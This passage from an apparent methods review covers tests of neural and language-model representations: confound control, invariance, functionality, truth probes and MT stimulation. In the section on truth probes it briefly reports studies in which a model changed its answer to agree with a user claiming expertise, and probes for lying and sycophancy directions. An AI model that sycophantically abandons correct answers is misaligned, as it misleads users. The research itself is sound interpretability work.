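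Even the full method does not exclude a response that simply adds coherence to distance, because such a response would pass both tests. Uncertainty should combine the two factors differently, since a larger distance helps little if the motion is almost invisible. In the five patients, distance did affect accuracy more when coherence was high. A stricter test would compare the response in each of the four conditions with the uncertainty a model predicts for it.

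### Decoding stripes from their edges

Studies that decode orientation from human brain scans show how a confound can survive in a design that appears well controlled. Neurons in V1 clearly respond to orientation, but researchers dispute what fMRI decoders detect when they identify the orientation of a striped pattern.

De Lange and Ekman (2018) explain in *Framing orientation selectivity* that neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in narrow columns, with columns for different orientations next to each other. Decoders can identify orientation from voxel responses even though a voxel usually covers many columns and so might be expected to respond about equally to every orientation.

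Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) proposed in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* that many of these studies had detected the edge of the picture. Experimenters often show stripes through a round window. Vertical stripes run parallel to the window's edge at the left and right, and meet it end-on at the top and bottom. Horizontal stripes do the reverse. The changes in brightness at the edge therefore depend on the stripes' orientation. Because V1 maps the visual field, each orientation produces a different pattern of activity across voxels. A decoder could tell vertical from horizontal by where the activity is strongest, even if every voxel contained an even mix of neurons preferring each orientation.

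If every trial uses the same window, the researcher can't remove this confound, because the orientation completely determines the pattern at the edge and the two never vary separately. Roth and colleagues used a computational model of V1 to predict how the edge would affect brain responses, and confirmed the predictions with fMRI. They concluded that the edge can wholly determine the orientation preferences that fMRI measures at a coarse scale.

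Later work limited this conclusion. According to *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, the edge effect was roughly large enough to explain a known bias, in which voxels respond more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. But other studies had decoded orientation from parts of V1 away from the edge, where the confound should be absent. The paper describes this as an impasse. The study used natural scenes instead of stripes, calculated the orientations present in each image, and found reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning.

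The edge is therefore a confound in some experiments but probably not the whole explanation. The dispute also matters for the study by Geurts and colleagues. If voxels' responses to orientation come partly from the edge, the calculated uncertainty may still predict confidence, but the model of the neural code would be wrong.

### Searching a language model for the path it rejected

When rats pause at a fork in a maze, activity in the hippocampus sometimes represents locations ahead along one path and then the other. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model's activations similarly contain information about a path the model is about to reject. The study shows how hard it can be to separate this information from other information in the prompt.

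The model was Gemma-4-31B-it, and the mazes were small text puzzles, which Sion calls worlds. Each world had two starting actions, A and B, and each led along its own branch of randomly named states to a reward. The model had to answer with the letter of the better action, and Sion recorded its activations just before the answer. The model solved all 60 shallow test puzzles and 48 of 60 deeper ones, so it could do the task.

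The probe's first target was the final state on the rejected branch. An early check found that in all 300 pilot worlds, this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program that only found the smallest number would therefore have appeared to represent the rejected path. Sion replaced the target with the second state on the rejected branch, which the probe had to pick from six candidates.

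#### The preregistered test

Sion fixed the probe and the standard for success in advance, then evaluated the probe once on sealed data. The test used 293 pairs of related worlds, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both worlds. The probe scored 0.020, below the 0.028 (1/36) expected from independent guesses.

A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195. The probe had to beat four baselines but beat only one, which scored 0. A probe score of 0.10 would have been well above chance but still worse than the text baseline.

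Later checks suggested that the probe had failed, so its low score was poor evidence about what the model represents. The probe compared the activations with fixed representations of the state names, and it could not reliably identify even a name that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. Simpler probes could decode the model's choice almost perfectly from the same kind of activations.

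#### A task that elimination could solve

In an exploratory follow-up, Sion represented each state by the model's activations when it processed that state's name. The best version of the new probe correctly identified the rejected state in about 69% of pairs.

But each world had only two states at the second step, one on the chosen branch and one on the rejected branch. If a decoder has both candidates and can identify the chosen state, it can find the rejected one by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, while the direct probe scored 0.688.

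In the framework's notation, let n be the chosen state and the pair of candidates. Knowing n determines the rejected state s, so H(s|n) is 0 and I(s;r|n) must also be 0. No probe or amount of data can then demonstrate conditional specificity. Sion cancelled a planned confirmatory test and redesigned the task.

#### The matched worlds

In the new task, the rejected branch split into two continuations of equal length. One led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the probe had to identify which was which. Sion built the worlds in pairs, and the continuation that led to the reward in one world led to the dead end in the other. Within each pair, the better action, the text of the chosen branch, the candidate names and the number of times each name appeared stayed the same.

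The order of the lines ruled out another rival explanation. In the main version, the two candidate names that the probe compared appeared before the first line that differed between the worlds. Later text cannot affect earlier activations, so the activations at those names had to be identical in both worlds, and Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit.

A decoder given only those activations and the model's choice receives the same input in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer in both. Because the correct answer switches, the decoder will be right exactly half the time. A decoder that reliably scores above 50% must be using the activations from just before the model's answer.

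Sion also had to change the statistical test. The original plan was to count pairs in which both answers were right, assuming that chance would produce 25%. But a probe with no relevant information might still tend to switch its answer between the two worlds. If it always switches, it gets both worlds right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the other half. In a simulation of this case, the original test gave a false positive every time. Sion then measured accuracy in individual worlds, with 50% as chance, and tested whole families of related worlds together, which reduced the false-positive rate to about 2%.

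In the first run, the probe failed a check on whether it could identify the first state of the chosen branch, so Sion treated its result on the rejected branch as inconclusive. With more data and a better choice of layer, it passed:

| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, from 12 candidates | 0.886 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 |
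| Continuation of the rejected branch, candidate names before the changed lines | 0.521 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, candidate names after the changed lines | 0.703 |

The main result, in the third row, is an accuracy of 0.521, which was not reliably different from 0.5 (p = 0.18, interval 0.480 to 0.557). In the fourth row, the activations at the candidate names could differ between the worlds, so the higher score can't be attributed solely to information from just before the answer.

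#### What the null result leaves open

The model may still have represented the rejected path despite this result. The interval is compatible with a small effect, and Sion estimated that a new test with 600 families would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The probe also read the model's state at only one position, so information about the rejected path could be elsewhere, for example at the lines that changed. It could also be in a form that this kind of probe cannot use. Passing the checks on the chosen branch makes these explanations less likely but does not exclude them.

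The difference between the two branches is suggestive, but the comparison is not fair. In Sion's analysis of the chosen branch with the candidate activations also held identical, accuracy was 0.712, but this analysis was unplanned and covered only 26 families.

A positive result would also have had limits, because the model could have found the rewarded continuation by working backwards from the reward, without simulating the path from its start.

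### Wording, timing and other surface features

Probes can use many shortcuts in text, such as the recent dates in Kazei's questions. Asking only about facts from the same year would hold the year fixed. A control is harder to find when the wording determines the feature, as when a list of instructions determines where a robot ends up.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The model saw the instructions and the robot's first and last positions, but never the positions in between. A probe that recovers those intermediate positions from the activations might have learned to carry out the instructions itself. To address this problem, Jin and Rinard kept the words of the instructions the same and changed what they mean.

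Jin and Rinard's control uses a second set of rules, under which the same instructions have different effects. If the activations only store the instructions, a probe should learn the positions under either set of rules. If it does better with the real rules, the model has probably done some of the computation needed to find the positions, provided that the alternative rules are no harder to learn. With this control, they found evidence that the model had learned to represent the hidden positions. The method is best suited to artificial languages, where researchers know the rules and can invent alternatives.

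Shortcuts also affect comparisons between models and brains. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) examined whether language model activations predict brain recordings because the two share structure. Speech and brain activity both change gradually, so even unrelated signals can appear to match. Jia therefore compared real activations with controls such as time-shifted activations and random numbers that changed just as gradually.

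Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none beat both that baseline and the best of the stricter controls. None of the 146 final assessments, which combined several kinds of evidence, supported a match between model and brain. The method did detect an artificial signal that Jia had added, so it could produce a positive result. But it could easily miss a small real advantage, since a model exactly as good as its eight controls would come first only one time in nine. However, Jia found that removing any one type of control did not change the overall conclusion.

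### Choosing which rivals to test

No study can test every possible confound, but some are much better candidates than others. A confound can create a false result only if it is related to both the feature of interest, s, and the internal state, r. If all the relationships are linear, a single confound can fully explain the correlation between s and r only if the product of its own correlations with s and r equals that correlation.

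In the original set of apples, colour has a correlation of 0.8 with both ripeness and response A. The product, 0.64, is exactly the correlation between A and ripeness, so colour alone could explain it. A rival with a correlation of only 0.3 with ripeness could not explain this result by itself. Weaker results are easier to explain away. A confound that correlates at about 0.32 with both s and r is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between them.

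One way to find candidate confounds is to try to predict the feature without using the internal state. This is how Sion discovered that the first target always had the lowest reward. For language models, sensible first candidates are length, common words, dates, the order of options and the answer the model gives. For uncertainty in brains, Walker and colleagues list confounds including reaction time, attention and task difficulty. For learning tasks, they add expected reward and how surprising recent outcomes were.

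Some confounds come from how the system processes its input, so they won't appear in a list of stimulus labels. Roth and colleagues used a model of V1 to show how the edge of a stimulus window could produce what looked like a preference for orientation. Researchers can expose such problems before collecting data by running the planned analysis on simulated responses that lack the proposed representation.

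Researchers should not hold fixed everything that correlates with the feature. Age helps cause ripeness in apples, so among apples of the same age, ripeness may hardly vary, and a real response to ripeness would then look like noise. Holding fixed an effect of the feature can cause a similar problem, as when researchers study uncertainty and hold fixed reaction time, which uncertainty affects. A negative result is informative only if the feature still varies enough once the confounds are held fixed.

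Unknown rival explanations remain, but experiments with different weaknesses can narrow them down. When striped patterns are shown through a round window, the window's edge could explain why a decoder recognises them. Such an edge is a much less plausible explanation for orientation tuning estimated from natural scenes, because each image has its own mix of orientations in different places.

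## Testing invariance: does the signal stay the same when other features change?

A response that carries information about ripeness among apples of a single colour may also depend on colour. Invariance tests check whether it does.

### How invariance differs from conditional specificity

A test of invariance varies the rival feature and holds the feature of interest fixed, which is the reverse of a test of conditional specificity. A change in the signal therefore counts against the claim of representation, whereas in a test of conditional specificity it supports the claim.

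Suppose that a mixed response, C, is high for these shares of apples:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 90% | 70% |
| Unripe | 30% | 10% |

Ripeness raises C by 60 percentage points whatever the apple's colour, so C is conditionally specific to ripeness. But C isn't invariant, because redness also raises it by 20 points whether or not the apple is ripe. A later process that used C to judge ripeness would misclassify 30% of unripe red apples as ripe, but only 10% of unripe green apples.

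If the four types of apple are equally common, response C has a conditional specificity of 0.30 and an invariance to colour of 0.94. Random error inflates the invariance score, as it did for response A, so researchers should also report the size of colour's effect.

### How to show that there is no effect

To claim invariance is to claim that a rival feature has no effect, and a study with too small a sample can miss a real effect. Suppose a researcher records C for 20 ripe red apples and 20 ripe green ones. If C truly occurs for 90% of apples of one colour and 70% of the other, a standard significance test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the researcher might wrongly report that C is invariant to colour. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 62 apples of each colour.

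Overlapping confidence intervals don't establish invariance either, because they don't show that two conditions are equal (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*).

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that any difference is small. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would matter, say 10 percentage points. The response counts as invariant only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 10 points of zero. Response B, from the earlier example, does not depend on colour and is high for 90% of ripe apples. With 20 apples of each colour, the interval would typically extend about 16 points either side of the estimate, so even B would fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the researcher would need about 155 apples of each colour.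 Halving the margin to 5 points would raise this to about 620.

The margin should depend on how strongly the response changes with the feature of interest. Ripeness changes B by 80 points, so a colour effect of less than 10 points would be comparatively small. The same recordings should also show that the response changes with ripeness, since pure noise could pass the equivalence test.

### Does the parietal cortex represent number or size?

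The parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, responds to how many items a person or monkey sees. The dispute over whether it represents number as such is largely about invariance.

Several findings support invariance. Pohl and colleagues cite studies in which parietal responses to number held across different visual layouts, across symbols and collections of items, and across sights and sounds. The result for sights and sounds is especially hard to explain by area or spacing, because sounds don't take up space on a screen. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports that the activity of parietal neurons in monkeys varied steadily with the number of items, from 2 to 32. The effect appeared within 100 milliseconds and did not depend on the items' size, density or colour.

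Other findings count against it. A 2013 fMRI study fitted an encoding model that gave each part of the parietal cortex a preferred number, the number it responded to most. This preferred number depended on the size of the items. If a site responded most to four small dots or three large ones, its activity alone would not show how many dots there were. In a 2004 study, activity in overlapping parts of the parietal cortex depended on both the number a numeral stood for and the numeral's size on the screen. These areas might therefore represent a general quantity that combines number with size.

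Pohl and colleagues suggest that both sets of findings could be right if the parietal code depends on the task. Neurons might represent a mixture of quantities most of the time, but represent number specifically when the task requires it. Their main evidence comes from *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities* (Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues, 2019).

In this experiment, 20 adults looked at dots in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. Each display had 6, 10 or 17 dots, in one of three average sizes, spread over a small or a large area, which made 18 kinds of display. In some blocks, participants remembered the number of dots and compared it with the number in a later display. In others, they did the same with the dots' average size. The tasks were about equally hard (86% and 85% correct), and overall brain activity did not differ detectably between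 them.

Castaldi and colleagues then trained decoders to identify the number of dots. The accuracies below run from the earliest visual area to the parietal cortex:

| Area | Attending to number | Attending to size |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 62% | 61% |
| V3 | 61% | 60% |
| V3AB | 64% | 58% |
| V7 | 65% | 58% |
| Parietal (IPS1–2) | 67% | 59% |
| Parietal (IPS3–5) | 67% | 58% |

All of these were above chance. Attending to number made number easier to decode in the later areas but made little difference in V1 and V3.

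The decoders could have relied on other properties of the displays, such as density. To check this, the researchers used representational similarity analysis. They fitted a regression that predicted the differences between activity patterns from number, dot size, field area, total dot surface and density together. Number improved the prediction in every brain area tested and in both tasks, but its contribution in the later areas was much larger when people attended to number. The contributions of the other quantities did not change significantly with the task.

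The contribution of number is evidence of conditional specificity, but testing invariance requires checking how much the other quantities contribute. Field area and total surface contributed less in the parietal cortex than in early visual areas, which suggests that the parietal signal is closer to invariant. However, density still contributed in the parietal cortex when people attended to size. Dot size had no detectable effect in any area, though a study of 20 people could miss a small effect.

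Castaldi and colleagues' results support part of the proposed reconciliation. Attending to number strengthened the signal for number, which would make a mixed response more specific to it. But the parietal cortex still carried information about number when people attended to size, so it does not represent number only when a task requires it. The neurons that Roitman and colleagues recorded also responded to number regardless of attention. *Automatic Processing of Numerosity in Human Neocortex*, which measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, found that part of the right parietal cortex was especially involved in distinguishing numbers even though no task drew attention to them. The evidence fits a signal for number that is always present and that attention strengthens, though other quantities may still influence it.

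### A population can pass where its neurons fail

Most V1 neurons that respond to the orientation of lines also fire more when contrast is higher. Suppose that one neuron prefers vertical lines and another prefers horizontal ones:

| Stimulus | Neuron that prefers vertical | Neuron that prefers horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, high contrast | 40 spikes | 10 spikes |
| Vertical, low contrast | 20 spikes | 5 spikes |
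| Diagonal, high contrast | 20 spikes | 20 spikes |

When the first neuron fires 20 spikes, the line could be vertical and faint or diagonal and clear. Neither neuron is invariant to contrast, but the ratio of their spike counts is 4 to 1 for vertical lines at both contrasts and 1 to 1 for the diagonal line. Someone with both recordings can therefore identify the orientation without knowing the contrast.

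Real V1 neurons behave somewhat like this. According to Pohl and colleagues, contrast changes the height of a neuron's response curve but not the curve's width or the neuron's preferred orientation, although the width may stay constant only if the neuron has adapted to the contrast. In a 2012 study they cite, individual neurons were not invariant to contrast, but a decoder could read orientation from the population regardless of contrast.

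The invariant quantity is one calculated from the population's activity, such as the ratio in the example. The activity itself is not invariant, because the total number of spikes still rises with contrast. A claim of invariance should therefore specify which quantity stays the same. Pohl and colleagues add that researchers still need to find out how later areas extract orientation from V1 activity.

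The same neurons can be invariant to one feature but not another. Complex cells, a type of V1 neuron, respond to stripes of their preferred orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall, but V1 responses to a line change when the line moves to another part of the visual field.

### When a signal does not carry over to another sense or task

If a response to an event's location is the same whether a person sees or hears the event, that is strong evidence that the response represents location. A response that tracks location only when the person sees the event may still represent it, because, as Pohl and colleagues point out, vision and hearing may each have their own representation of the same feature. This result would be evidence against a single representation shared by the senses, but not against a visual one.

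Failures across tasks are similarly ambiguous, because the brain may represent a feature only when a task requires it. An experiment by Michael and colleagues, which Walker and colleagues describe, shows that whether a signal passes the invariance test can depend on how the feature is described. Participants sorted images by shape on some trials and by colour on others. One brain signal followed their uncertainty only about the feature they were sorting by.

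This signal fails as a representation of uncertainty about shape because it stops following shape when the task changes. It is better described as representing uncertainty about the current decision, since it works for both features. A study that used only shapes could not have distinguished between these descriptions.

Some location cells in the hippocampus fire at a fixed distance from a reward or landmark, wherever it is in the room, while others fire at a fixed place in the room, wherever the reward and landmarks are. Each group fails an invariance test that the other passes, because the two groups represent different kinds of location. A failed test can therefore mean that the feature was described incorrectly, rather than that there is no representation.

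### Probes for truth and negated sentences

Much of the research on this question in language models concerns probes for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. But their datasets contained no negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein added some, and report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

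A probe can do well on ordinary sentences by detecting whether the words belong together. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. If all the training sentences are affirmative, the words belong together exactly when the sentence is true, so no analysis of those sentences could separate the two properties.

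Later work suggests that the outcome depends on which layer the probe uses. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a probe that always scores the false sentence higher has an AUROC of 0.

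Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. These probes still captured the relevant information, since reversing their answers would have made them almost perfect. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences also worked on negated ones. A researcher who tested only one layer could therefore have concluded either that the signal stays the same under negation or that it doesn't, depending on the layer.

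Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that success on negated sentences depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. They trained probes on affirmative sentences from six topics and tested them on negated ones, using models of increasing ability. Poulis and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the probes generalised well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to broad sets of questions. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, also found that negation did not affect their probes' performance. But other changes to the sentences did reduce it, so they concluded that the representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

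Negation is therefore no longer a general objection to truth probes, but the 2024 result still shows that high accuracy on one kind of sentence does not establish that a probe detects truth.

### Training on one domain and testing on another

Researchers usually test whether a probe generalises by training it on one domain, such as cities, and applying it unchanged to another, such as medicine. This test is easier to pass than the formal test of invariance. If activations were fully invariant to topic, true sentences would produce the same distribution of activations in every topic, and so would false ones. Any probe would then have the same AUROC in every topic. But a probe can also work in every topic when the activations differ greatly between topics, as long as those differences don't affect its output.

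Even the probe's own score may change with the topic. Suppose it gives true sentences about cities a score of 2 and false ones −2, but gives true medical sentences 7 and false ones 3. The AUROC is 1 within each topic, because true sentences always score higher than false ones. But a researcher who counts any sentence scoring above 0 as true will classify every medical sentence as true. Researchers can test invariance more directly by comparing the scores of true sentences across topics, and doing the same for false ones.

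Changing the dataset usually changes several features at once, so Mishra and colleagues varied them separately. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to casual online language. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters:

| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
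|---|---|
| Medical specialty | about 0.03 |
| Writing style | about 0.10 |
| Dataset (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Dataset (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues rewrote some of the MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions and found that the difference in format did not explain the larger fall. They conclude that the probes partly detect the structure of the dataset. The results for style may slightly overstate how well the probes perform, because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer for each style. For the new datasets, they fixed the layer in advance.

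How well a probe works also depends on how much reasoning the statements require. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on a two-city version helped little, and that probe scored 0.57 on the five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on those statements. Some information about truth was therefore available, but the two-city probe failed to detect it. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

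### What a failed transfer can mean

A probe trained in one domain can fail in another even if the model represents truth the same way in both. Suppose activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones in every domain. The second is 3 for true sentences about cities and −3 for false ones, but in medicine it is 3 or −3 at random. A probe trained on cities can rely mainly on the second number and therefore fail in medicine.

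A probe trained on cities might weight each number by how much it differs between true and false sentences, which gives weights of 1 and 3. It would classify every city sentence correctly. In medicine, the first number would contribute 1 or −1 to the score and the second would contribute 9 or −9. The second would always outweigh the first, so the probe would be right only half the time. Training on both domains would favour a probe that relies on the first number, which works in both.

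*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used sentences that were true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these types generalised well to the others. But they scored only about 0.55 on two other tests:

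- In the sycophancy test, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.
- In the inverted test, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including these two, so the poor transfer did not show that a general direction for truth was missing. Probes could also transfer well even though some of the information about truth was specific to a domain. After the researchers removed the most general directions from the activations, new probes still did well in the domain they were trained on but fell towards chance in the others.

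The inverted test also shows why researchers need to look at how a probe fails. With the labels reversed, the probe would have scored close to 0 if it detected only ordinary truth and close to 1 if it detected whether the model was following the prompt, so its score of 0.55 fits neither explanation.

Poor transfer between two probes does not show that the model uses separate mechanisms. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, that contribute most to the directions for lying and for sycophancy. Across 12 models, 40% to 87% of these heads were the same for both, although the full probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

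A probe's score can also fall because the new data contain less information about the quantity it predicts. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small networks to combine the results of simulated studies, a task in which the best possible prediction is known. When the data changed, the share of variance that a probe explained for one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The maximum share explainable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the share explainable from simple features of the input rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe had recovered 78% of the range between the simple-feature share and the maximum before the change and 82% after it, so its lower score did not indicate a worse representation.

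A probe that transfers to a new dataset needs a similar check, because the two datasets can share clues in their wording. Garg re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent, including the claim that they represent truth, and found that the input text alone largely explained the results behind some of them. Researchers should therefore run the same transfer test on a classifier that uses only the text.

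The context can also change while the sentence stays the same. Poulis and colleagues found that, at least for simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct produced truth directions almost at right angles to those found without the question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a claim can move from the factual side of such a direction to the non-factual side during a conversation. This happened mainly to claims relevant to the conversation, while general facts stayed where they were.

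These reversals count against the claim that the direction represents truth in every context. The direction may instead represent what is true within the conversation, much as the brain signal in the sorting task followed uncertainty about whichever feature mattered. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with conversations in which a claim is false in reality but true in a story the user and the model are telling.

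## Testing functionality: does the system use the signal?

A signal can pass every test described so far and still have no effect on what the system does. The remaining question is whether later processing gets its information about the feature from this internal state.

A change in behaviour is evidence of functionality only if it makes sense as a change in the perceived feature, such as eating unripe apples as if they were ripe. A blow to the head also changes what people eat, but that doesn't make the injured area a representation of ripeness. The effect can also show up in neural activity before any behaviour. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, researchers stimulated the frontal eye field, an area that helps to control eye movements. Neurons in a visual area called V4 then carried more information about stimuli at the corresponding location.

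### From prediction to intervention

Evidence for use comes in several strengths, and each of the weaker kinds leaves an explanation on which nothing uses the state.

| Evidence | In the apple experiment | What could explain it without use |
|---|---|---|
| The state predicts behaviour | The response is higher when the participant eats | The response and the choice both follow ripeness, by separate routes |
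| It does so with the stimulus fixed | For the same apple shown many times, the response is higher when the participant eats | Hunger, attention, or feedback from the choice |
| It predicts errors | When the response is high for an unripe apple, the participant eats it | The response shares its errors with another response that the participant relies on |
| Altering it changes behaviour | Raising the response makes the participant eat more unripe apples | The alteration also affected something else |

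Suppose that responses B and D each follow ripeness with 10% error, and the participant relies entirely on D. If their errors are independent, B still matches the choice on 82% of trials, because B and D are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. But B doesn't predict the choice once ripeness is held fixed. The participant eats 90% of ripe apples whether B is high or low.

If B instead shared all of D's errors, like the unused copy in a neighbouring patch of brain described earlier, it would predict every choice, including the mistakes.

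Pohl and colleagues give several examples of the intermediate kinds of evidence. One uses the flat projection of a rotating transparent cylinder, which people and monkeys see turning first one way and then the other, although the image stays the same. Activity in a motion area of the monkey brain predicted which rotation the animal reported. In another, the activity of single V1 neurons predicted better than chance which orientation monkeys reported, even when the image contained no oriented signal.

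Errors are most informative when they match the content of the internal state. A lapse of attention could weaken the response and cause mistakes, but the mistakes would go in both directions. If the participant eats unripe apples when the response is too high and rejects ripe ones when it is too low, a lapse explains the errors much less well.

### Choice probability and its causes

Neuroscientists often summarise this kind of evidence with choice probability. They sort trials with the same stimulus by the animal's choice, then calculate how often a neuron responds more strongly on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. A value of 0.5 means the response and the choice are unrelated.

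For example, suppose a neuron fires 12, 15 and 18 spikes on three trials when a monkey reports upward motion, and 9, 13 and 14 spikes on three trials when it reports downward motion. There are nine ways to pair an upward-report trial with a downward-report trial. The neuron fires more spikes on the upward-report trial in seven of them, so the choice probability is 7/9, or 0.78.

Choice probabilities for real sensory neurons are usually much closer to 0.5. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, describe three explanations for values above it:

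- The neuron's activity influences the choice.
- The developing choice influences the neuron, through feedback from later areas.
- Something else, such as a recent reward or a planned movement, influences both.

*Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that choice probabilities may arise from top-down feedback. In a study that Pohl and colleagues describe, choice-related activity in motor areas fed back into early visual areas before the response. An unused neuron can also have a high choice probability because its random fluctuations are correlated with those of neurons that the animal does use.

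Hou and colleagues tried to separate these sources. They recorded spikes and local field potentials from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, in two monkeys that judged moving dots, and from V4 in two others that judged shapes. Local field potentials are voltage fluctuations around an electrode that partly reflect the input an area receives. After the team injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, the field potentials became weaker but did not disappear.

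| Frequency of the field potential | Choice probability before the drug | After the drug |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The low-gamma correlation remained when the local neurons couldn't fire, so it does not depend on their output, and at least part of the choice signal in these areas comes from elsewhere. Signals below 30 Hz largely reflected the outcome of earlier trials. The loss of the high-gamma signal fits a causal role for local spikes, but it would also happen if feedback had been driving those spikes. The monkeys performed worse under the drug, which is stronger evidence that they used both areas.

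### Information that stimulus, state and choice share

Intersection information counts only the information in the signal about the stimulus that is also information about the choice. It can't exceed the information shared by any two of the three variables (stimulus, signal and choice).

Suppose that a recording carries 1 bit about whether an apple is ripe and an independent bit about whether the participant is hungry, and that the participant eats exactly when hungry. The recording then also carries 1 bit about the choice, but the choice is independent of ripeness, so intersection information is 0. If the participant instead ate exactly the ripe apples, intersection information would be 1 bit.

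This helps researchers decide what to alter. If both the number and the timing of spikes carry information about a stimulus, but only the information in the number is also reflected in the animal's choices, the number is the better target for an intervention.

### Lesions and stimulation in a motion area

Some of the clearest evidence of use comes from MT, the site of the 1990 stimulation experiment mentioned earlier. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments that damaged, recorded from and stimulated this area. More than 90% of MT neurons respond selectively to a direction of motion, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns.

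In the task, a monkey kept its eyes on a central point while a patch of dots appeared to one side. A chosen percentage of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and received a drink if it was right. The monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

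They first injected a toxin that destroyed about 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, one monkey's thresholds in the opposite half of its visual field were three to eight times as high as before. Its thresholds in the other half did not change, and neither did its ability to judge the orientation of faint stationary stripes. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

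With daily practice, the first monkey recovered completely within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly. MT therefore contributes to these judgements, but other pathways can partly compensate for damage to it.

A lesion can't show what the lost activity represented. As Newsome and colleagues point out, MT might merely keep another area active while that area carries the information about direction. Recordings made this less likely. Of 60 MT neurons, 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's own when the researchers calculated how well an observer could judge direction from each neuron. (They called this observer's success rate "choice probability", which is not how neuroscientists use the term now.)

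Stimulation provided a more specific test. The researchers looked for sites where neighbouring neurons preferred the same direction, and matched the position, speed and axis of the dots to those neurons. On a random half of the trials, they sent 10-microamp pulses through the electrode, 200 per second, while the dots were on the screen. If the monkey relied on these neurons, the current should make it report their preferred direction more often.

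The current did shift the monkeys' choices. At one site, the shift was equivalent to having an extra 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and at another, an extra 20.1%. The team tested 62 sites in three monkeys and found statistically significant shifts at 30, of which 29 were towards the preferred direction. With a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce about three significant shifts, split roughly evenly between the two directions.

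A general boost to another area would not explain why the shifts followed the neurons' preferences. In one case, stimulating two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart biased a monkey's choices in opposite directions. Lesions and stimulation also have different weaknesses, since lesions can disrupt processing in ways unrelated to the content of the lost signal, while current may spread to other neurons.

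The conclusion is limited to conditions like those in the experiment. Newsome and colleagues chose dots that would drive MT neurons strongly and provide little information that other mechanisms could use. Monkeys may rely less on MT when they watch ordinary moving objects.

### A region that predicts choices better than it controls them

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, seemed an even better candidate for a role in these decisions. While a monkey watches moving dots, many LIP neurons gradually become more active if the monkey is going to choose a target in the part of space they respond to. Their activity rises faster when the motion is stronger, as a running total of the evidence would.

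In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP in a similar task and then silenced each area with muscimol. They used electrodes to check that nearby neurons had stopped firing.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
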